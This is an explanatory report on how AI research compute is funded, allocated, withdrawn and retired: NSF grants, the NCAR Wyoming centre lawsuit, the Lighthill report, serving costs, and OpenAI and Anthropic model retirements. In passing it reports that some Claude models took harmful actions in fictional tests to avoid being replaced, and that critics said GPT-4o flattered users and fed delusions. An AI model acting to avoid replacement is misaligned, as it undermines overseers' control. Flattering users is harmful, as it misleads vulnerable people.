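The study estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours, or roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year with its 5,448 GPUs. Either the numbers contain a mistake, or they measure something much broader than the hours people actually use.

The study's survey relied on volunteers. *Call for input*, from the technology trade association techUK, invited replies from anyone who used or expected to use advanced computers for AI. People with large needs had more reason to respond, and Technopolis warns that users of the national machines are probably over-represented. DSIT's questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked about both current and expected future use, and people may expect to use a lot of computing if it is free.

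Technopolis also used five years of publication records to look for growth by subject. References to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. That suggests demand for compute will come from more departments, but a historian can write about AI without using a GPU, and percentage growth can look large when the starting number is small.

### Comparing accepted with rejected applicants

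A better test would compare researchers who won computing time with similar researchers who applied and didn't get it. Of these studies, Hao and colleagues' comes closest because it includes 613 unsuccessful ICLR papers. But those projects all had enough compute to produce a finished paper, so the comparison misses projects that ended when an allocator refused a request.

An allocator could use its own records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. They should be much more alike than winners and losers as a whole, who differ because reviewers prefer teams with clear plans and experience. A later difference between applicants near the cut-off would therefore more likely be due to compute. Allocating compute by lottery among equally good proposals would provide stronger evidence.

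This only works if a programme rejects enough applicants. ACCESS would be a poor choice, since in one recent round it gave the average project 90% of what it had asked for. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme, which awards time on the largest American machines, would be a better one. Shu and colleagues put its success rate at 23% in one place and about 9% in another, and either rate would leave plenty of rejected teams to follow.

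The comparison would also need to include what each team studied afterwards. A team that didn't get the computing hours it wanted might run a smaller experiment, borrow GPUs from a colleague, or change its topic. Counting papers would not reveal a change of topic, because the team might publish as many as before.

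## What happens when funding or control of a computer is withdrawn?

A research team can lose its grant while the computer it uses keeps running. The computer can also shut down during the grant because nobody will pay for electricity and staff. Or the funder can transfer the computer to a new operator, who may run it with different staff and priorities.

### Fewer grants from the same budget

In the 2025 fiscal year NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, Allen and Taufer report. If researchers had sent in the same number of proposals as the year before, that fall in the success rate would have meant 27% fewer grants. So NSF probably received about 9% more proposals:

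0.80 ÷ (0.19 ÷ 0.26) ≈ 1.09

A likely cause of the drop in the number of NSF grants is a shift toward paying for more of each grant at the start. NSF can pay for a three-year grant in yearly instalments or commit the whole sum in the first year, which leaves less money for other grants that year. In 2025 the White House pushed for more up-front payment, most visibly at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Allen and Taufer instead read the figures roughly as a sign that money is flowing to fewer, larger efforts.

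Suppose an agency spends $60 million a year on three-year grants of $600,000 each. If it pays in annual instalments of $200,000, it can start 100 grants a year, with $20 million going to the new grants and $40 million to those from the previous two years. If it switches to paying up front while keeping its total spending the same, it still owes $40 million on the old grants in the first year, so it can start only 33 new ones. It can start 67 the next year and 100 the year after.

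Even a partial switch has a large effect. If this agency paid up front for just one new grant in eight, it would start 80 grants that year instead of 100. NSF already paid many grants in full, so its actual calculation is more complicated. Still, how long the drop lasts could help distinguish the two explanations. A drop caused by a change in payment should fade within a few years, while one caused by bigger grants would last as long as the grants stayed big.

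These figures cover all of NSF, and the evidence on AI projects is indirect. In a survey of PhD-granting computing departments in the US, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science, but the first deadline was about six weeks later, which favours universities that already have a team and a grants office. NSF's programme for early-career computing faculty is inactive. There is plenty of money for AI research, but small labs may find it harder to get.

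Research on how AI affects people is more clearly at risk. In April 2026 NSF announced that it would close its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, which gives out about $247 million a year. Researchers and university departments sued in November. They said the projects that would "never proceed" included work on the use and effects of AI, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. This is a prediction by plaintiffs who want the directorate restored, and it gives no count of the AI projects involved.

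A lab that loses its grant may keep its GPU-hours, because ACCESS doesn't require a research grant and neither NSF nor the host has to cut the lab off. But the grant often pays the student who was going to use those hours. Losing an NSF grant can also reduce a lab's hours when ACCESS trims its largest awards.

### Grants cancelled halfway

Agencies can also cancel existing grants. Between January and July 2025, the Trump administration cancelled more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Agencies searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The researchers' lawyers said NSF had cancelled projects on the diversity of leaves and of bacteria on plant roots.

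The researchers sued, and lower courts ordered the agencies to restore almost all of the grants. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, with no recorded dissent, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. Neither article names a cancelled AI project, but a keyword search could easily flag one because machine-learning researchers often write about the diversity of their training data.

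A court can restore a grant's funding more easily than the project it supported. The researchers' lawyers listed staff and students among the losses. A professor who gets a grant back after a year may have to hire and train a new team, and any computing time that came with the old project may have expired.

### When nobody pays the running costs

If a computer loses its operating funding, every project on it stops, even good projects with secure grants. This threatened to happen to Encanto, a machine in New Mexico, when its operator couldn't pay its bills. Users usually get some warning before an ageing machine is retired, but they may get much less in a budget crisis.

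Users can't easily replace lost funding themselves. The NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center in Cheyenne costs nearly $30 million a year to operate, maintain and support. In the year before its operator went to court in 2026, 3,752 researchers used it, which works out to about $8,000 per user. Some labs could find the money, but others couldn't, and the remaining labs would each have to pay more because much of the cost doesn't fall when users leave.

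An allocation office can also lose its funding, as ACCESS may when its award ends in 2027, but the computers it allocates are funded separately.

### NSF decides to move a supercomputer

The Wyoming centre didn't lose its operating money. NSF decided to take it away from the organisation that ran it.

The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a non-profit consortium of 129 universities, manages the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for NCAR, which opened a supercomputing centre in Wyoming in 2012. UCAR holds the title to the centre's building and has always run it, but its agreements with NSF allow the agency to order a transfer to someone else. A separate agreement between UCAR and its Wyoming partners mentions the University of Wyoming as a possible new owner.

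The centre mainly serves weather, climate and atmospheric research. It houses the Derecho supercomputer and a smaller cluster, Casper, for AI and data analysis. NCAR researchers have used its computers to develop CREDIT, open-source software for training AI models that forecast the weather. The centre's users come from more than 400 institutions, so a change of operator could affect many users outside Colorado.

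The plan to move the centre began in the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) drafted a memo in November 2025 about breaking up NCAR and transferring some of its facilities. On 16 December OMB's director, Russell Vought, announced the break-up on social media. NCAR and UCAR had received no warning. The next day NSF told them it would ask for the public's views, and in January it invited comments by 13 March.

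On 4 February, the acting chief of staff of the National Science Foundation (NSF) told a subordinate to "pursue" a transfer of the supercomputing centre run by the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) to the University of Wyoming. Eight days later, an NSF grants officer told NCAR in a letter that the agency "has decided to transfer stewardship". The letter gave no reason beyond a "review and restructuring effort", and barred NCAR and its parent organisation, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, from commenting publicly on the restructuring without approval. In its public announcement, NSF said it was working with everyone involved to keep the centre running without interruption.

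OMB wanted to keep the supercomputer but change what people used it for. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an internal email in which a staff member wrote that NSF would continue to fund the machine but the administration would "refocus its work away from climate". Another official listed NCAR's computing laboratory and two weather laboratories among the parts worth defending because of their work on water forecasting, AI and other computing tools. Under such a plan, an AI project might have kept or even gained computing hours while a climate project on the same machine lost them. The emails don't show how the University of Wyoming would have divided the time.

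### Both sides' arguments

UCAR sued on 16 March 2026 and asked in April for a preliminary injunction to stop the transfer while the case went on. It argued that NSF had no authority to order the transfer, had skipped the required procedure, and was punishing Colorado for exercising its powers as a state. UCAR also challenged other federal actions against NCAR, including the end of an agreement to fund climate research.

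NSF answered that it hadn't made a final decision. Under US law, courts can generally review an agency's action only once it is final. The government's lawyer, Marianne Kies, told the judge in May that UCAR was "in the wrong court at the wrong time", Pampuro reports in *Research center urges block on transfer of Colorado supercomputer*. NSF said that UCAR was still running the centre under its existing agreement and that no potential replacement had yet submitted a workable proposal. Kies also said that NSF couldn't have broken the rules for making a decision if it hadn't made one.

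UCAR's lawyer, Michael Purpura, replied that NSF was confusing the decision with carrying it out. He said the government began to describe the transfer as something it was merely pursuing only after UCAR sued.

The University of Wyoming filed its own brief against an injunction, arguing that UCAR wouldn't suffer the financial harm it feared because its contracts could move to the university with the centre. The argument was reasonable, but some suppliers' contracts didn't allow a transfer, or allowed it only if the supplier agreed. Ending one contract early would cost half of its remaining value.

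### The June injunction

On 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the transfer, giving his reasons in the *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*.

Jackson first had to decide whether NSF's action was final, and found that it was, because in its February letter NSF announced a decision and told NCAR to start work on it, with new plans and a revised budget. At a meeting in March, an NSF official had also called the transfer "a decision made" and, when asked why, said it was "because NSF has said so."

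The judge then found that UCAR would probably win its claim that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency action without adequate reasons. NSF had given no explanation, had never complained about UCAR's work, and had promised to provide the kind of facilities that UCAR already provided. It had also asked for comments but made its decision a month before the comment deadline. NSF admitted that it hadn't properly considered the approximately 2,500 responses it received.

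NSF's partial answer to the complaint about comments was that its January call said the supercomputing centre was "being considered separately". Jackson rejected this because the same call also said NSF was exploring a transfer of the centre. Even if a higher court sided with NSF on that point, NSF would still have given no explanation, which Jackson treated as enough to decide the claim.

Internal messages mentioned NCAR's climate research and its diversity programmes, which were possible reasons for the government's decision. Jackson refused to count them because a court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it acted, and NSF hadn't given these. He added that they wouldn't explain the decision very well, because NSF meant to leave the research with UCAR and move only the operation of the computers.

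Jackson also wrote that retaliation against Colorado may have played a part. The announcement came the day after President Trump attacked the state's governor for refusing to release a former county clerk from prison, and the administration took several other steps against Colorado that same week. But OMB had been planning the break-up since November, so the quarrel can't fully explain the decision. Jackson didn't need to settle the question, and he made no finding on UCAR's constitutional claims.

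A preliminary injunction keeps the current arrangement in place until the court decides the case. NSF could still win, or it could start again, consider the comments, give its reasons and reach the same result. The agreements that allow a transfer still exist. The order also doesn't settle the centre's funding in future years. Congress kept NSF's 2026 budget close to the previous year's but declined to protect NCAR, according to Skeptical Science's *The future of NCAR remains highly uncertain*.

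The injunction still appears to be in force. The Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (2026) listed no appeal or later ruling at the start of December, though such lists can be out of date. On 20 August, an environmental group filed a separate lawsuit over NCAR's closure, according to SEJ's *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (2026).

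### The staff who left first

UCAR kept control of the Wyoming centre, but some of its staff left. From December 2025 to April 2026, eight employees left the laboratory that supports the centre's computers. Four of them gave the organisation's uncertain future as a reason, and one mentioned the transfer. Another 16 left other UCAR laboratories or facilities from the end of January, and nine left a division that runs programmes for the wider research community.

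Some of the 33 would have left anyway, and the first departures came before NSF's February decision, though perhaps not before Vought's announcement. Still, a specialised team of about 60 runs the centre full time, so small losses matter. UCAR estimated that filling each vacancy and training the new person would take between six months and three years, and the threat of a transfer was putting applicants off.

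Users felt the effects while every machine was still running. Three positions in the group that helps researchers use the supercomputers were vacant, and UCAR told the court that support had become much worse. A newcomer whose training job keeps crashing may need that help more than extra GPU-hours.

The court order doesn't identify any AI project that stopped. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, reported that several critical projects had paused and that equipment was up for sale, but he was describing NCAR as a whole, which also operates aircraft and observatories. The court record does show that an announcement alone can damage a computing centre, and that an injunction doesn't bring back the people who have left.

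### The Lighthill report

A funder can also give up on a field. The best-known example in AI comes from Britain. In 1972 the Science Research Council (SRC), which paid for most university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill worked mainly on fluid flow and had no stake in the subject. The SRC published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in 1973.

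Lighthill divided the field into three parts. The first, "advanced automation", built machines for practical jobs such as reading printed characters. The second used computers to study the brain and the mind. He thought both were worthwhile, although progress had been slower than people had hoped. The third was a "bridge" between them and consisted largely of building robots. Its supporters hoped this work would produce general principles of intelligence that would help the other two. Lighthill thought it had failed, and that the other two would do better if they stayed close to industry and biology respectively.

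His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs of the time searched through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a 20-step problem has 10²⁰. A program that did well on a toy problem could therefore be useless on a real one. Faster computers would help only a little, since a machine ten times as fast could search just one step further.

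The SRC printed several replies with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle category as basic research. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, thought the best reason to study AI was to learn about the human mind. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham shared much of Lighthill's scepticism. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's work on intelligent machines, defended his field in print and then in a televised debate.

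The American researcher John McCarthy took Michie's side in that debate and later reviewed the report. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out his own subject, how any system, human or machine, can solve problems. McCarthy also said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was about how to avoid it. He was right that they already knew about it, but Lighthill's complaint was that they had made little progress on it, which was hard to deny in 1973.

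Edinburgh had the most to lose. Its robot, Freddy, could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car, but the project lost its support. In 1974 the university reorganised its AI work into a new department and moved Michie into a small unit of his own. AI research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Some accounts say that only two universities kept their support, while others say that these three did.

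Losing money didn't always mean losing computers. Michie had wanted an American PDP-10, the machine that the leading US laboratories used. Later in the 1970s the SRC, which had turned against robots, put a computer from the same family, a DECsystem-10, at Edinburgh. It was better than the machine AI researchers there had before, and they used it to write a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. But time on a shared computer couldn't replace the engineers, parts and workshop that Freddy's builders needed.

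Historians disagree about how much effect the report itself had. The usual account is that it started an "AI winter" in Britain, a long period with little money or interest. Jon Agar, who studied the SRC's records, argued in 2020 that the council had steered the supposedly independent review from the start. If so, the report may have justified a decision that officials were already leaning towards. Edinburgh's researchers were also quarrelling before Lighthill wrote the report, which would have made the group hard to fund in any case. Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, because the field as a whole kept growing. His argument is mostly about the United States, and Edinburgh could have had a bad decade while AI did well elsewhere.

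The British government returned to AI research in 1983 as part of the Alvey programme, a large research effort in computing. By then some of the people who had worked on Freddy had gone abroad.

### How projects adapt

The easiest response for an AI lab is often to move to another machine. A saved training run for the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections is about 100 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under two minutes. Copying a climate group's petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) at the same speed would take more than nine days, and real transfers are usually slower. Many of the Wyoming centre's projects also depend on simulations and data collection that run for years without a break.

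A lab that moves to another computer has to win a new allocation, which can take months, as well as copy its files. Its software may not run well on the new hardware. Code written for NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, needs changes before it will run on the Intel GPUs in Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer. A lab that has just lost its grant may have no one left to make those changes.

A lab can also shrink the project. If it trains on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the compute it needs grows with the square of the model's size, because a bigger model also gets more text. With half of its 4,100 GPU-hours, the lab could still train a model with 5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. With a tenth, it could train one with 2.2 billion. That may matter little if the question is about a training method, but it may make the study impossible if the question is about something that only larger models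 can do. Freddy's builders would have found it harder to shrink their project, because an incomplete robot is of little use.

Donors can replace public money, but they choose what they pay for, as donors did with Harvard's Kempner Institute and companies did with some of their contributions to NAIRR. Donors may also prefer to buy a new machine than to pay the electricity bill for an old one. They are therefore better suited to replacing a lost research grant than to covering a gap in a computing centre's running costs.

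Some researchers go to court instead. The University of California researchers have won injunctions and permanent settlements, including a settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency that would restore $19 million if a judge approves it. But a lawsuit takes lawyers and time, and it can work only if the agency has broken the law. Unsuccessful applicants have no grounds to sue over NSF's lower success rate, because nobody has a right to a new grant.

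Other researchers join a company. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer. People who want to train the largest models therefore have good reason to leave a university even when their funding is secure, and a cut may affect only when they leave. They get far more compute at a company, but they may have to drop their interrupted project if the company doesn't want it.

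## What does it take to keep a trained AI system running?

A lab can give up its GPUs when a training run ends, but serving the model takes hardware for as long as anyone wants to use it, even during hours when nobody sends a question. A lab can therefore complete its research on one allocation and find that no one has agreed to pay to keep the model running.

Shared computers are better suited to training a model than to keeping it running. TACC and Harvard's Kempner Institute stop ordinary jobs after two days, and many grants of compute last a year or less. A model that has to be available at all hours can't work within these limits, so some universities and national laboratories now run separate services for such models.

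### A year on one GPU

The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections took about 4,100 GPU-hours to train. Keeping it on one GPU all year takes about twice that:

24 hours × 365 days = 8,760 GPU-hours

After 171 days, serving the model on one GPU has used more GPU time than training it did. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rough price used earlier for OpenAI's research budget, the training run costs $8,200 and each year of service costs $17,520. At $3, a year of service would cost $26,280. Buying may be cheaper for a lab that needs the GPU around the clock all year. A $30,000 H100 that lasts five years costs about $6,400 a year, including electricity at Québec's prices but not the rest of the server or the staff.

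The bigger the model, the longer one copy must run to use as many GPU-hours as training did. At 20 tokens of text per parameter, a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train, or about 410,000 GPU-hours. But its weights take up only ten times as much memory, about 140 gigabytes, which two H100s can just hold. One copy would have to run on them for 23 years to match the GPU-hours used in training. Serving would reach that total sooner only if the model had enough users to need many copies. For a small academic model, one copy that sits mostly idle can be the main expense.

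Several small models can share a GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model fill 14 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. The rest can hold the intermediate results of each conversation, which take about one gigabyte per 2,000 tokens in a typical older model of this size. With one model loaded, there is room for roughly 60 conversations of that length at once. With three, there is room for about 35 in total, which is plenty for three labs with a few users each, but answers come more slowly when all three models are in use at once.

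A host can wait to load a model until someone requests it. An inference service at Argonne keeps some models in memory and loads others on demand (ALCF, 2025). Moving a 14-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 seconds, but the user may first have to wait for a free GPU.

| Arrangement | GPU-hours per model per year | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, always on | 8,760 | $17,520 |
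| Three models on one GPU, always on | 2,920 | $5,840 |
| One GPU, loaded for four hours on 250 working days | 1,000 | $2,000 |

A model costs least per person when many people use it. Purdue University gives more than 1,000 people access to more than ten open-source models on its own hardware, according to *Providing On-Prem GenAI Inference Services to a Campus Community*, which calls the approach cost-effective. If 100 people shared one always-on GPU, it would cost about $175 a year per person. A lab's specialised model with five users would cost about $3,500 per person on the same GPU, so it is much less likely to be kept running permanently.

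### What can come back after a service ends

If a service shuts down but the model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model again. The 7-billion-parameter model would need one GPU. Its users would lose the old web address and any extra software the service had added, but they would get the same model. The largest public models are harder to restart because few labs have enough GPUs to load one.

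Sometimes a model's weights survive but nobody can run them, or only their owner can. If a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can't run them until it decides to share them. A lab may also have lost the software needed to run the weights, which includes a program that arranges the numbers into a network and a tokenizer that splits text into tokens. Both depend on other software that changes every year. An engineer may be able to repair or rewrite the missing code, which is usually far cheaper than another training run.

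If every copy of the weights is gone, the lab has to train the model again, which would take at least another 4,100 GPU-hours. The new model would probably perform about as well but wouldn't give identical answers, since training normally starts from different random numbers. A lab that had also lost its training text couldn't reproduce the original model even that closely.

Losing the weights is the easiest of these outcomes to prevent. The weights take up fourteen gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so keeping a copy costs almost nothing and uses no GPU time.

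### Academic models that stop working

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) warn that software and models from academic research often become inaccessible or inoperable when the people who built them move on or maintenance funding ends. The paper summarises the conclusions of a March 2025 workshop, supported by NSF, on AI in mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy and materials research. The warning is based on the shared experience of people in those fields, not on a count of abandoned models.

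A student who keeps an old model working gets little credit, and nobody pays for the work after the grant ends. Ferguson and colleagues describe new AI tools that become stranded because they rely on software that no one maintains any more.

The paper proposes treating models as infrastructure. A national repository with stable, long-term funding and expert staff would keep models working and open to the public long after the original grants had expired. It could be an expansion of NAIRR. The paper also suggests a national service of research software engineers, who help scientists write and maintain code. For data, it proposes the arrangement NSF already uses for computing centres, in which universities run the facilities and the federal government pays.

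The GPUs for a repository of 100 small models could be quite cheap. Giving each model its own GPU would take 876,000 GPU-hours a year, or $1.75 million at $2 an hour. But if most of the models were idle most of the time, the host could load them on demand onto ten GPUs for $175,000 a year. Salaries for the people who keep 100 sets of old code working might well cost more than that.

A national repository would also make many models depend on one budget. If the government cancelled its funding, every service would stop together, although the models would survive if other institutions kept copies of the weights and code. Ferguson and colleagues argue that a computing service can recover quickly from a lapse in funding, but that nobody can recover large datasets once they are gone.

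Researchers can avoid running a model themselves by paying a company for access to its model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The lab pays only for what it uses. According to the paper, grants rarely allow for this, although NSF and the Department of Energy have started to arrange access with model providers. The drawback is that the company decides when to withdraw the model.

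### Who pays for shared services

Argonne, a Department of Energy laboratory, runs a service that keeps AI models loaded for researchers. The service is always on, and a model's lifetime is "not tied to your own workloads" (Salim, 2026, *ALCF Inference Service*), so one researcher's project can end without shutting down the model for everyone else. The service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a program written for a commercial model needs few changes.

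TACC's equivalent is called Sagebrush. NSF is paying $5 million to triple the system's size, including $3.5 million for AI chips, according to its supplier, SambaNova (2026). Sagebrush runs models on dedicated hardware so that they don't take over machines built for simulations. TACC wanted chips that use less power than GPUs and don't need liquid cooling, according to SambaNova's *How TACC Runs On-Premises AI Research on SambaStack*, though a supplier has an interest in describing a customer's choice favorably.

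SambaNova's announcement doesn't say when NSF's money for Sagebrush runs out or how TACC will spend the other $1.5 million. If all of that went on operations, and they cost 15% of the hardware price a year, as NSF expected for other machines, it would last just under three years:

$1.5 million ÷ (0.15 × $3.5 million) ≈ 2.9 years

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) aims to host the largest open models so that scientists can run reproducible experiments on them, according to its award description on HigherGov, a site that tracks government spending. Northeastern University leads the project in partnership with the University of Illinois centre that operates NSF's DeltaAI cluster. NDIF lets researchers see the calculations inside a model, which they need to find out how it arrives at an answer. An ordinary API returns only the answer. Universities could download the same weights, but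 few could afford the GPUs to load the largest models.

NSF funds NDIF with $9 million, and US researchers use it for free, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. If NSF didn't renew the award, the open models would still exist, but experiments that depended on NDIF's hardware and software would have to stop or move elsewhere.

Short extensions are common for machines like these. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center reports that NSF gave $999,999 to keep Neocortex, a system built around Cerebras's very large AI processors, running until 31 May 2027. A researcher who builds a public tool on a service with an end date needs a plan for what happens to the tool afterward.

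### From Frontera to Horizon

Even a well-funded supercomputer eventually wears out or becomes too slow to be worth its electricity. The Texas Advanced Computing Center retired its flagship, Frontera, in October 2026, after more than seven years and 8 million jobs, according to FOX 7 Austin's *UT Austin launches Horizon, the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer* (2026). Its successor, Horizon, has since opened to early users with 4,000 GPUs.

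As with any change of machine, a team that moves from Frontera to Horizon has to copy its files, adapt its software and win a new allocation. Copying the files may be the easy part, but the team has to move anything stored only on Frontera's disks before TACC switches them off.

The software takes longer, because a careful team will check that its model still gives the same answers on Horizon's processors. Teams whose simulations don't run on GPUs may need another machine until 2027, when TACC will add more CPUs to Horizon.

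Horizon's facility expects 10,000 to 15,000 users a year and will choose projects through peer review, according to TACC's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists* (2025). TACC's resources as a whole have more than 30,000 users a year, Stanzione reports, so users aren't guaranteed a place on the newest machine.

Separating the two jobs also means that a model served on Sagebrush, which has its own hardware, doesn't have to move when TACC replaces a supercomputer.

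### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Companies have much more hardware than universities, but they also shut models down, sometimes citing compute as the reason. The clearest recent case is OpenAI's video generator, Sora. In March 2026, six months after launching Sora as an app, OpenAI announced that it would close it. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September for the end of the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

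Sora cost about $1 million a day while its users fell from about a million to 500,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Sora burned a million dollars a day*. That is about $2 a day for each remaining user. If all of that money went to GPUs at $2 an hour each, it would pay for about 21,000 running around the clock.

Yet $1 million a day is only about 0.7% of the $50 billion OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. The shortage of hardware probably mattered more than the cost. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* summarises the Journal's reporting that OpenAI wanted to free computing resources for its coding and business products.

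OpenAI also had product reasons for discontinuing Sora. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Copyright owners had complained, and some people inside OpenAI worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. But Sora might have kept its GPUs if it had been popular and profitable, so the compute and product reasons are hard to separate. OpenAI kept the research team and told it to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The company never published Sora's weights, so nobody else can restart the service.

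### GPT-4o and the safety argument

OpenAI gave different reasons for removing GPT-4o, a model with unusually devoted users, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use. The announcement didn't mention cost or compute.

OpenAI didn't publicly mention safety as a reason for dropping GPT-4o, but officials said in internal meetings that it was partly because the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. This account comes from people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose story To Vima reprinted as *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model*. Critics said the model flattered users and encouraged delusions, and 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms to ChatGPT users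 were going through a California court. Some users credited GPT-4o with saving their lives.

OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. It could do this because it still had the weights and could spare the hardware.

Developers kept API access after February, but it is due to end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave them three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. The schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice. Under the same policy, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

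When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that researchers have adapted to their own tasks through its fine-tuning service, so the researchers lose that work too. A lab that adapts a public model can keep the result.

### Claude's retirements and the promise to keep weights

Anthropic retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired 13 versions of Claude between July 2025 and November 2026, with a standard minimum of 60 days' notice. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired exactly a year after its release. Academic review can easily take longer than 60 days, so a model may no longer be available when reviewers ask for another experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

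In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of those it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional tests to avoid being replaced. The most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own. Anthropic calls the promise a low-cost first step. It doesn't give anyone access to the weights, and it leaves open what would happen to them if the company closed.

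The expensive part is service. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models. A minimal service might be surprisingly cheap, though. Suppose that each of the 13 retired versions needed one server with eight GPUs:

13 × 8 × 8,760 ≈ 911,000 GPU-hours a year

About 900,000 hours of hardware time at $2 an hour costs $1.8 million, or about 0.01% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but even 100 times as much hardware would cost only about 1% of that spending.

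Spare copies alone can't explain why the company retires models so quickly. Popular old models need far more than one server, and each needs reserve capacity for its own busy periods. Serving everyone from one larger pool would waste less. Engineers must also keep every model working as chips and surrounding software change. Commenters on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about which cost matters most. One argued that running an old model once a month would take negligible compute, unless its software was hard to reinstall. Another expected occasional use to cost nearly as much as full-time service.

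Claude Opus 3 is the only model so far that Anthropic has kept available after retiring it. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it, as can developers who ask, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Anthropic chose it because many users and researchers found it especially interesting, and hasn't promised the same for other models. Researchers who need another retired model can use it only if Anthropic decides to run it again.

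## What conditions can be attached to compute?

Whoever gives out compute can decide what people may use it for. A government can reserve GPU-hours for fusion research, make users share their results, or refuse people with ties to certain countries. A company can donate access to its model for work on one disease. Some policy researchers think governments could steer AI as a whole in the same way.

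### Compute as a way to govern AI

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program, but two teams can't use the same GPU at full speed at once. The largest training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. The chips' owners can count the hours people use and refuse access. A few companies also dominate the design and manufacture of the best chips, so a government has to deal with only a few suppliers.

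Governments could use this control to see who is building powerful systems and to enforce rules on them. They could also steer research by allocating more compute to the people and projects they favour and less to others. One aim might be to develop protective technologies, such as AI that defends computer networks, before the dangerous ones they protect against. Sastry and colleagues give NAIRR as an example of allocation already in use.

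The paper also discusses a much more drastic idea, a "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most of the world's best AI chips at market prices and release them at a pace it thought safe. If AI was advancing too fast, the reserve might fill only half of each order for six months. The paper's 19 contributors disagree about which of its ideas would be desirable, and they warn that a reserve could give someone too much power.

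Allocating compute is much easier on a shared research machine than across a whole industry. The host knows who has an account, the scheduler records every GPU-hour, and staff can lock people out. But these records don't show what a job is for. A cloud company can use the chip-hours it bills to rule out a giant training run, but not to distinguish a model for designing medicines from one for designing poisons.

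A funder could also give researchers money and let them choose how to spend it. Many economists prefer cash to aid in kind, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and half of the researchers in the 2022 Georgetown survey would have spent extra money on staff first. A grant of GPU-hours already carries one condition, because the lab can spend it only on computing.

### Approved purposes and national priorities

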